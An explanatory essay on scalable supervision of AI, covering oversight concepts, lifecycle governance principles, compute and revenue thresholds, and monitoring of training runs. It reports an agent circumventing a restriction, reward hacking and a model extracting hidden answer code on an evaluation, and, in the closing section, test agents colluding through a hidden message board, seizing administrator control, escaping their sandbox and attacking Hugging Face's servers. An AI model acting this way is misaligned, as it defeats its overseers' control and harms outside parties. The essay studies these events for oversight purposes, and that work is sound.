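# Scalable supervision of AI: overseeing development, use and updates to prevent dangerous uses

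## What scalable supervision means and how it is supposed to prevent harm

Scalable supervision is the principle that people should monitor AI systems, and restrict them where necessary, during development, use and updates. The methods should keep working as the systems become more numerous, faster and more capable. Supervision aims to prevent dangerous uses, in which an AI system endangers human safety, whether a person is directing it or it is acting on its own. The principle draws on how governments supervise banks, technical research into judging the work of machines, and international declarations about the "lifecycle" of AI, but it has no founding text.

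A *model* is the program at the core of a modern AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers, rather than on rules written by hand. *Training* automatically adjusts these numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning*, one form of training, each attempt at a task receives a score, called a reward, and the adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A *classifier* sorts requests, answers or actions into categories such as harmless and suspicious. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

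### Supervision, oversight and control

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, concerns the companies that train the most capable models of their time. It defines supervision, in the regulatory sense, as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors have both. They can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, examine a product before its launch and require changes. Discretion means that they can act before a fixed rule is broken, starting with informal advice and going on to delay a launch if the advice fails. Whether governments should hold such powers over AI companies is disputed, and Wills himself lists arbitrary decisions and undue deference to industry among the drawbacks.

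The definition also fits a company's safety team watching its own model. To prevent harm, supervisors need both information and the power to act on it. A team that can read every log still can't prevent harm if it has no power to stop anything, and an official who can halt a release won't know which ones to halt if they see only the company's press statements.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide supervision differently, into *control* and *oversight*. Control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Examples are programmed limits, a sealed-off computing environment and a person who must approve an action. Oversight reviews the system after the fact, or works at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them and change incentives. The two divisions do not match. Manheim and Homewood would count a regulator's order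 to delay a release as oversight, since it belongs to governance, but the order prevents nothing until someone inside the company uses a control to carry it out. They make the same point, that preventive oversight depends on control, about an alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour.

Oversight after the event is not enough for dangerous uses whose harm can't be reversed, such as the release of a pathogen. It can work for bank fraud, one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, because a bank that discovers a fraud the next morning can often reverse the transaction. They are also sceptical of the phrase "human in the loop", because many such arrangements include a person only to tick a box, and the designers never meant that person's judgement to count. They argue that no existing method of supervision is adequate for some deployments, and that a developer who claims otherwise should have to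 say which risk the method addresses and how it could fail.

### Development, use and updating

Development runs from the first plans through training to internal testing. Use begins when anyone, including the company's own staff, puts the model to work. Updating covers further training, new tools or instructions, modified copies, and changes of purpose, even if the software stays the same.

Checking an AI system only before release misses problems that depend on how it is later used or changed. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on an adult passenger to take over when rain blocks the sensors. If the operator starts using the car to carry children, the plan fails, even though nobody has altered the car. Customers can also alter a model directly by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of extra training on chosen examples. This can undo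 safety training that an evaluator has already tested.

Supervising only the released product leaves the opposite gap. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on Wills, argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise before release, when a company uses its newest model for AI research. Thieves could steal the model, or it could copy itself out of the company's control or undermine the safety of its successors. Filters on customers' requests would not detect any of this. The argument is a forecast and rests partly on analogies with finance and nuclear power, but any scheme tied to product launches does have this gap. The essay adds that problems can begin and end between scheduled examinations. Examining only updates would also be insufficient, since a person can spend months learning to misuse a model that has not changed.

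### Four things that grow

The word "scalable" covers several problems, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious obstacle to supervision is the volume of use. As a hypothetical example, if a reviewer can read 500 conversations a day and a service handles 100 million, reading them all would take 200,000 reviewers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one of two reasons supervision is hard to scale. More money would help, as would any inexpensive filter that picks out the conversations worth reading.

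Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of speed, because each reviewer is still slow. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs fell into a feedback loop and sent prices crashing within minutes. Tallinn and Ngo use this example in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* to show how quickly automated behaviour can escape the control of the people responsible for it. Engineers have long handled machines that outpace human reactions by fixing limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection. But this approach requires designers to know all the situations in which the limits must hold, and an agent that can browse, write code and send messages meets situations that nobody listed.

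The number of systems and versions grows too. A million uneventful days with one version are some evidence that it is safe, but there is much less evidence for a new version or a copy that a stranger has modified. The number of companies is a smaller worry. According to the essay on continuous supervision, only three to six US companies are at the frontier, few enough to watch each closely, though this may change as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

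Last, an AI may become more capable than its supervisor. Tallinn and Ngo point out that chess and Go experts already struggle to tell a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves. Even unlimited staff and time would not be enough, because reviewers could read everything and still be unable to judge it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the technical research field of *scalable oversight* as covering only this case, the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's.

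In practice, the four pressures occur together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives both speed and complexity as reasons why people cannot monitor every action of an AI system, and adds the commercial reason that customers often automate a task to avoid overseeing it constantly. An automated reviewer helps with volume and speed, but somebody must then supervise the reviewer too.

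### From cleaning robots to delegates

The term "scalable supervision" dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) used it in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body for the same problem. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, so it excludes deliberate misuse.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put a stray phone aside. The designer can test its success well by asking the office staff whether they have lost anything, but cannot ask about every item during training. The robot therefore learns from signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt on the floor, and by that measure sweeping the mess under a rug works as well as removing it. To make better use of the limited checks, they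 proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts and has to learn which of the easier signals predict it. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts to see whether the agent would learn nearly as fast as when it sees them all. They also considered having a person approve risky actions, but recognised that these might be too many or come too fast to review. The agent would then have to judge well which of its own actions need a check, and so would do part of the supervision itself.

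Six years later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used the term "scaling supervision" for techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI with fewer but better human judgements. The researchers tested an extreme version, in which people labelled no answers as harmful or harmless. Instead, people wrote a list of about ten principles for the model to follow, and they still judged which answers were helpful. The model answered harmful requests, critiqued each answer against one of the principles and revised it, and the researchers trained the model on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles. The researchers used its choices to train another model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

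Bai and colleagues said the idea depends on the supervisor's capability keeping pace with that of the system it watches, and on the supervisor staying aligned with people's goals. They also warned that automating decisions further may obscure how those decisions are made. Much of the later research on AI supervisors is about when those two conditions hold.

Tallinn and Ngo come closest to turning the technical idea into a principle of governance. In their proposal, called supervised delegation, an AI system makes decisions and carries out tasks on request but has no lasting goals outside the task, and people continuously monitor and evaluate what it does. They treat development and use as one ongoing cycle, in which users report misunderstandings and unrequested actions and developers train the next system on those reports. A user can judge whether a system stayed within its task far more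 easily than anyone can judge the long-run consequences of its actions. Supervision limits the system's autonomy, however, and competition creates pressure to loosen that limit because a system that need not wait for human decisions can act faster. Tallinn and Ngo also don't expect human evaluation to remain sufficient. They look to AI tools and AI supervisors to extend it, though they call AI supervisors speculative.

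### What international principles require

Governments arrived separately at the idea of overseeing AI throughout its lifecycle, and mostly described it in general terms. Under the OECD's *AI principles*, which member countries adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, organisations that build or run AI should apply risk management "to each phase of the AI system lifecycle on an ongoing basis". Where appropriate, there should be mechanisms to ensure that systems threatening undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The safeguards should address both intentional and unintentional misuse.

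The G7 countries built on this in their Hiroshima process principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Canada's industry department, ISED, describes the principles' focus as "considering the entire AI lifecycle" in its *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. The G7 governments want developers to test systems before release and keep looking for incidents, emerging risks and misuse afterwards.

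Chinese bodies have used similar language since 2019, when the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles call for governance "throughout the entire lifecycle of AI products and services", systems that are "easier to audit and monitor", and enough vigilance to "detect and resolve possible problems in a timely manner". The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, followed with its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which lists a "whole-process, all-element governance chain" among its aims and locates risks at every stage from design to maintenance. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it arranges the safety guidelines by lifecycle stage and grades risks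 on five levels according to the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote its call for human control "at critical stages" and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. They stress that the framework is not binding, though they expect it to feed into standards that are.

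Updating gets the least attention in these texts, and systems that help improve themselves get almost none. Smart Dubai's *AI Principles* are a rare exception, stating that development of such systems should be "disclosed and tightly monitored and controlled for risk".

There is wide agreement on when supervision should happen, but the principles rarely specify how it should keep up with AI systems. The Chinese frameworks come closest, since version 1.0 includes registration for systems above a capability threshold and version 2.0 includes the graded levels. These provisions help a regulator decide which systems to examine more closely, but they don't provide a way to review a million actions an hour. Binding law has a similar gap. Manheim and Homewood criticize the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, for relying on human oversight without evidence that it is an effective safeguard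 and without clearly defining what it requires, which leaves standards bodies to decide what it should involve.

### From a sign to an intervention

For supervision to prevent harm, the danger has to leave a visible sign, and someone with the authority to intervene has to notice the sign, judge it correctly and act in time. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the only indispensable requirement of oversight, and add understanding of the system and time to act. Wills's definition adds authority.

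Several things have to go right for a tenant to stop a gas leak in a block of flats. Natural gas has almost no smell, so suppliers add one to make leaks noticeable. The tenant has to smell it, recognise it as gas and not the drains, have the key to the cupboard with the shut-off valve, and turn the valve before something sparks. If everything else works but she has no key, the gas keeps flowing as if nobody had smelled it.

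Small weaknesses add up quickly. If each of the five links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one link held only one time in ten, the chain would hold just 10 per cent of the time even if the other four were perfect. With two independent chains of 0.59 each, the chance that at least one holds rises to 1 − 0.41², or about 0.83. This is the best argument for supervising in every phase, since a danger missed in testing may still be found in use. The numbers are illustrative, and independence is a generous assumption because an evaluator and a monitor who share a blind spot will miss the same thing.

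Growth in AI weakens particular steps in supervision. Greater volume makes warning signs harder to notice, and greater speed leaves less time to act on them. New versions make earlier judgements unreliable. Capability beyond the supervisor's own does the most damage to judgement, and can also make the signs themselves misleading. In an experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluator was attentive and had full authority over the reward, but this did not prevent the mistake.

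Where evidence of danger appears depends on how the danger arises. In deliberate misuse, the evidence is in a person's requests, which may be spread over many conversations or accounts, and that person has good reason to disguise it. In an accident, nobody intends or hides the harm, but nobody may be looking for it either. Tallinn and Ngo class the Flash Crash as this kind of accident. The remedies also differ, since suspending an account stops a misuser but doesn't fix a design fault that affects every customer.

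Unauthorised action by an agent needs separate treatment because the user's request may be harmless. A classifier reading requests would rightly let it pass, while the agent goes on to open files or contact outside systems that the task never called for. Supervisors therefore have to look for evidence in the agent's actions. Tallinn and Ngo propose a strict standard for judging these, under which developers may penalise even a beneficial action in training if it went beyond the delegated task. Such overreach also differs from an ordinary equipment fault, which does not change under inspection, because training by human approval can reward a system for influencing the people who approve. Supervisors can penalise the manipulation they catch, but Tallinn and Ngo observe that this still leaves an incentive for manipulation that is hard to detect.

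## Deciding which systems to supervise, and how closely

Suppose a supervisory office has 40 examiners and 2,000 AI models to watch. If each examiner works 50 weeks a year, the office has 2,000 person-weeks, or one per model. A thorough examination by four people over twelve weeks takes 48 person-weeks. If the office divided its time equally, no model would get the thorough examination that might reveal a serious danger. It could instead examine 25 models thoroughly, using 1,200 person-weeks, and still spend about two days on each of the others.

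The figures are invented, but a company's own safety team faces the same choice. Supervisors usually sort systems into tiers, with heavier duties and closer checks where they expect the worst harm. The results then depend on the sorting rule. If the most dangerous model lands among the other 1,975, it gets only two days of checking. If a harmless one lands among the 25, it takes up 48 weeks of work that another model needed, and its developer bears the cost of complying with the heavier duties. The first mistake is usually worse when the harm can't be reversed, but a supervisor who guards against it by putting every system in the top tier again has only a week to check each one.

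Lawmakers and companies mostly sort AI systems by the amount of computation used in training, what the model can do, the size of the developer, or the field in which customers use the system. Most schemes combine two or more of these criteria.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

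That model would be above the European Union's threshold and well below the American ones. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as the law stood on 27 July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (The Legal 500, 2026).

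Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more compute than that. The New York State Senate (2026) used the same threshold in its amendment of the state's RAISE Act, as did the Illinois General Assembly in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only California's law is in force so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the largest developers must file a disclosure statement from the same day, but they have until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

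Compute is a useful criterion because it is easy to measure and developers know the figure early, since they have to reserve the machines before training. The AI Act's drafters relied on this in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which tells providers to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. A supervisor can then start work before the model is finished. California's legislature similarly requires the state's technology department, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

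But compute measures the effort put into training a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. A badly planned training run can use 10²⁶ operations and produce a mediocre model. In the EU, providers may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that their model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

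The opposite mistake, leaving a dangerous system unsupervised, is harder to correct because nobody has a reason to report it. A modest model trained only on protein sequences might be more useful to someone designing a toxin than a far larger chatbot. The American laws cover only models with broad training data and general-purpose output, so they would exclude it on both grounds. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original definition included distilled models, as the National Law Review noted, but the amended text has no such clause.

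Changes in training methods also make compute thresholds less reliable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their skill to reinforcement learning after the main training run. The three state laws partly fix this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training. They still don't count the compute a model uses while working on an answer, so a developer can get better results from the same model by letting it work longer, without moving closer to the threshold.

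### How a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *f* each year, a capability level that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁶ ÷ *f*ᵗ after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10²⁵ operations after 1 ÷ log₁₀ *f* years, which is about 2.1 years if *f* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *f* is 6.

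Suppose a capability took 10²⁶ operations of training in January 2026, just enough to reach the American threshold. A developer could reproduce it with a tenth of that compute by early 2028 at the slower rate, or by the spring of 2027 at the faster rate. The new model would be as dangerous as the original, but its developer would not count as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois unless it had also trained a larger model.

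The true rate is uncertain. Ball puts the improvement at about 400 per cent a year but gives no source, and the phrase could mean fourfold or fivefold, which would make the tenfold fall take 1.7 or 1.4 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. On those figures, a tenfold fall takes about 2.2 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.9. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict ordinary text. A supervisor needs to know how fast the compute required for skill at cyberattacks or biology is falling, and that rate may be quite different.

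The largest training runs also keep growing, which creates the reverse problem. Ball's main complaint about fixed thresholds is that they cover more and more ordinary models over time, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross Europe's lower threshold within months.

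So no fixed threshold can both single out frontier models and catch every dangerous capability. Over time, more routine models exceed it, while more efficient methods produce existing dangerous capabilities in models below it. Raising the threshold excludes more routine models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

Updating is also slow. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the July text is still 10²⁵. California's technology department must recommend changes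 to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

### Measured capability

Regulators can instead test for the dangerous ability itself. EU law already makes capability the formal criterion, and compute only triggers a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that capability benchmarks should supplement the compute figure. Because compute is easier to measure, it makes sense to use it to produce a shortlist, then use capability tests to remove models that lack the dangerous ability and add those that the threshold missed. Finding the missed models requires someone to examine systems below the threshold.

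The American laws leave it to the largest developers to set capability levels and publish them, along with the measures they will take when a model reaches them. The levels must address "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

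The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It is Critical if it could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set similar thresholds. Under one of them, a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed stricter security and stricter controls on use.

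Levels like these give a supervisor information that an operation count can't. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity but not in biology, the company knows which requests to watch and which experts to hire. The levels also tie how closely a model is supervised to its stage of development or use, since a Critical model needs protection before anyone outside the company can use it.

Testing takes much more specialist work and time, though, and it can't be complete until there is a model to test. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools, so capability rules miss abilities that testing did not reveal. They can also wrongly include a model that answers exam questions about viruses but would be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

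The company also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the level and runs the test for a product it wants to sell. Under SB 53, a large developer may not make materially false statements about its framework, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The developer can still choose a level that its next model is unlikely to reach.

### Developer size

Size is the easiest thing to measure because a company's accounts already contain its revenue. All three states treat a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws apply this revenue test in addition to a compute test, so they don't cover a bank with huge revenue but no frontier model of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they also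 don't cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them.

The large developers have most of the duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, assess the risks of their internal use of frontier models, and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents to the state.

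New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced that threshold with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. This replaced a measure of the activity that creates the danger with a measure of the ability to pay for compliance. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, spent half of it on training and had few customers would have been a large developer under the first version. Under the second, it would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model.

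California's legislators acknowledged this gap but did not close it. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption spares many harmless projects, but it would apply equally to a dangerous model that a university trained for such research.

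### Field of use

The AI Act also sorts AI systems by their purpose, separately from how it sorts general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires chatbots and deepfakes to be identifiable as such, and leaves most other AI alone. The duties for high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027. Those for safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts start on 2 August 2028.

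Sorting systems by field draws on what regulators already know. A medical regulator, for example, can recognize a dangerous dose that an AI laboratory might miss. This approach also doesn't require estimating how powerful the underlying model is. But somebody has to classify every application, in thousands of businesses that may know little about AI, and reclassify a tool whenever a business finds a new use for it.

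The Act's tiers include some systems that could hardly hurt anyone physically. A simple program for ranking job applicants, for example, may face strict duties because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. For human safety, the dangerous uses that the tiers can miss matter more. Someone can ask a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack without declaring a high-risk use, and an agent may move between fields in a single morning, from booking travel to working inside a company's payment system.

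### Regulating developers or regulating uses

These weaknesses are behind a long-running dispute about where the main legal burden should fall. One side would regulate the use of AI and leave its development largely free. Its supporters argue that harm happens in use, and that most malicious uses are already crimes. In their view, a student and a poisoner can have the same knowledge of chemistry and differ only in what they do with it, so rules on developers would restrict both in order to stop the poisoner.

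Ball accepts much of this. He thinks that enforcing existing law after the fact should remain the main way of policing illegal conduct with AI. But he objects to relying on it, first because he thinks use-based schemes tend in practice to become preventive paperwork for businesses throughout the economy, which makes them more burdensome than their supporters expect. His second objection is about scale. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have 10,000 cases to pursue under a purely use-based system. That system might require nothing of the developer whose model made the frauds possible, even though one change to the model or one filter on the service might have stopped most of them.

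Defenders of use-based rules can answer that developers don't know their customers' circumstances and will block legitimate work to protect themselves. They can also argue that a central AI regulator would be a target for lobbying. Ball agrees about the lobbying, and expects professions that compete with AI to press such a regulator for rules that hold the technology back. He would prefer competing private bodies that developers join voluntarily in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. So it is possible to support rules on developers without supporting a government supervisor.

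He also distinguishes regulating the developer from regulating the model. Companies now change their models almost weekly, so a rule attached to "the model" has nothing stable to apply to. A rule attached to the company can cover all its models, public and internal, along with its research practices and security. This fits the concern, raised in the essay on continuous supervision, that the worst dangers may arise inside a company before release. Existing law already does some of this. California's definition takes effect when training starts, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover even models that never leave the company.

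How closely to watch those few companies depends on further assumptions. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and quickly building up regulators' expertise. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers know best how to invent safety measures but lack the incentive to put the public first, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They concede that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more specific rules. The assumption about regulators looks the weakest, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

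The disagreement is much smaller when different kinds of harm are considered separately. Rules on use are enough for damage that can be put right afterwards, such as a lender's program wrongly refusing a loan. They are a poor defence against irreversible harm or thousands of simultaneous attacks, because the developer is often the only one who can see the pattern or change the model in time. The case for supervising developers is much stronger for these harms, except when the model's weights have been published. Ball admits that developers often can't monitor the use of such models. When someone runs one on a private computer, the developer sees nothing, and the police may hear of it only after the harm.

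## Supervising a model while it is trained and tested

A developer building one of the most capable models has to start watching it long before release. Someone decides at several points whether to continue: when the data is ready, during reinforcement learning, when an unfinished version shows a new ability, and before staff and then customers start using the model. The company makes nearly all of these decisions itself. Much of the detailed public evidence about them comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because it published an account of what its staff had seen, and when, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

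### Choosing the data and the tasks

Researchers who assemble the huge collection of text used to train a model can remove documents that would help someone make a pathogen, using a classifier to find them. They can then check the result by asking the trained model questions that those documents would have answered. Suppose the collection holds 10,000 dangerous documents and the classifier finds 99 per cent of them. The model still learns from the other 100. A stricter setting would catch more, but it would also delete harmless virology that a vaccine researcher might need. An agent with a web browser can look up some of what the filter removed, so filtering matters most for models that people download and run without the developer's other safeguards.

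Reinforcement learning also needs tasks for the model to attempt and a program, called a grader, to score the attempts. Mistakes in the tasks or the grader can teach the model bad habits. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task on 8 May 2026 that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attempted to get around the restriction.

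OpenAI has since proposed that people and AI agents both review the tasks before training. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers would repair broken tasks and look for opportunities for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the intended work. Fixing or removing a bad task at this stage is easier than finding and training away the habit a model has learned from it.

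### Watching reinforcement learning

A model's behaviour can change from one day of reinforcement learning to the next, so supervisors watch the run as it happens. They can examine the model's actions, its scores and, in many models, its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the July incident. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions, its reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.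 An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. The rule applies to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation used to run the models it covers.

Supervisors can also learn from trends that no single alert would show. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Agents searched for hidden files and grading code more often as the run went on, and the training reinforced the habit. OpenAI analyzed this trend only after the damage was done. One such search could be a fluke, but a rising rate gives the training team a reason to stop and repair the tasks.

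A model's chain of thought is useful to read only if it reflects what the model is doing. If developers penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down its intention. For this reason METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also measures "monitorability" during training and before release. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

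### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers save copies of a model during training and test them for dangerous abilities. The three companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, planned to test models during training, before release and after release, and set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate for the risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, the company extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until it had secured the computers they ran on.

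These tests should give the model its best chance. An ability may appear only with the right *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry) or a large enough token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

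Testers often switch off refusals and filters too, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. The most dangerous tests therefore use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they have to run in a *sandbox*, a computer environment isolated from other systems.

Even a well-equipped test needs somebody to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

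| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

Counting a cheated task as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such tasks out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

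METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI had caught incidents by monitoring internal use and then shared them, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR added that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR also warned against treating its evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had to approve the published text, though METR says this did not lead it to change any conclusions.

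The reassurance covered only what OpenAI was monitoring. A month later, Sol took part in an attack during tests for which nobody had turned on the chain-of-thought monitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing Sol and a more experimental internal model on ExploitGym, a measure of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. They found ways to exchange messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet. Without being told to by any person, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, in search of material that would help with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

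OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response hadn't understood how important the messages between agents were, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

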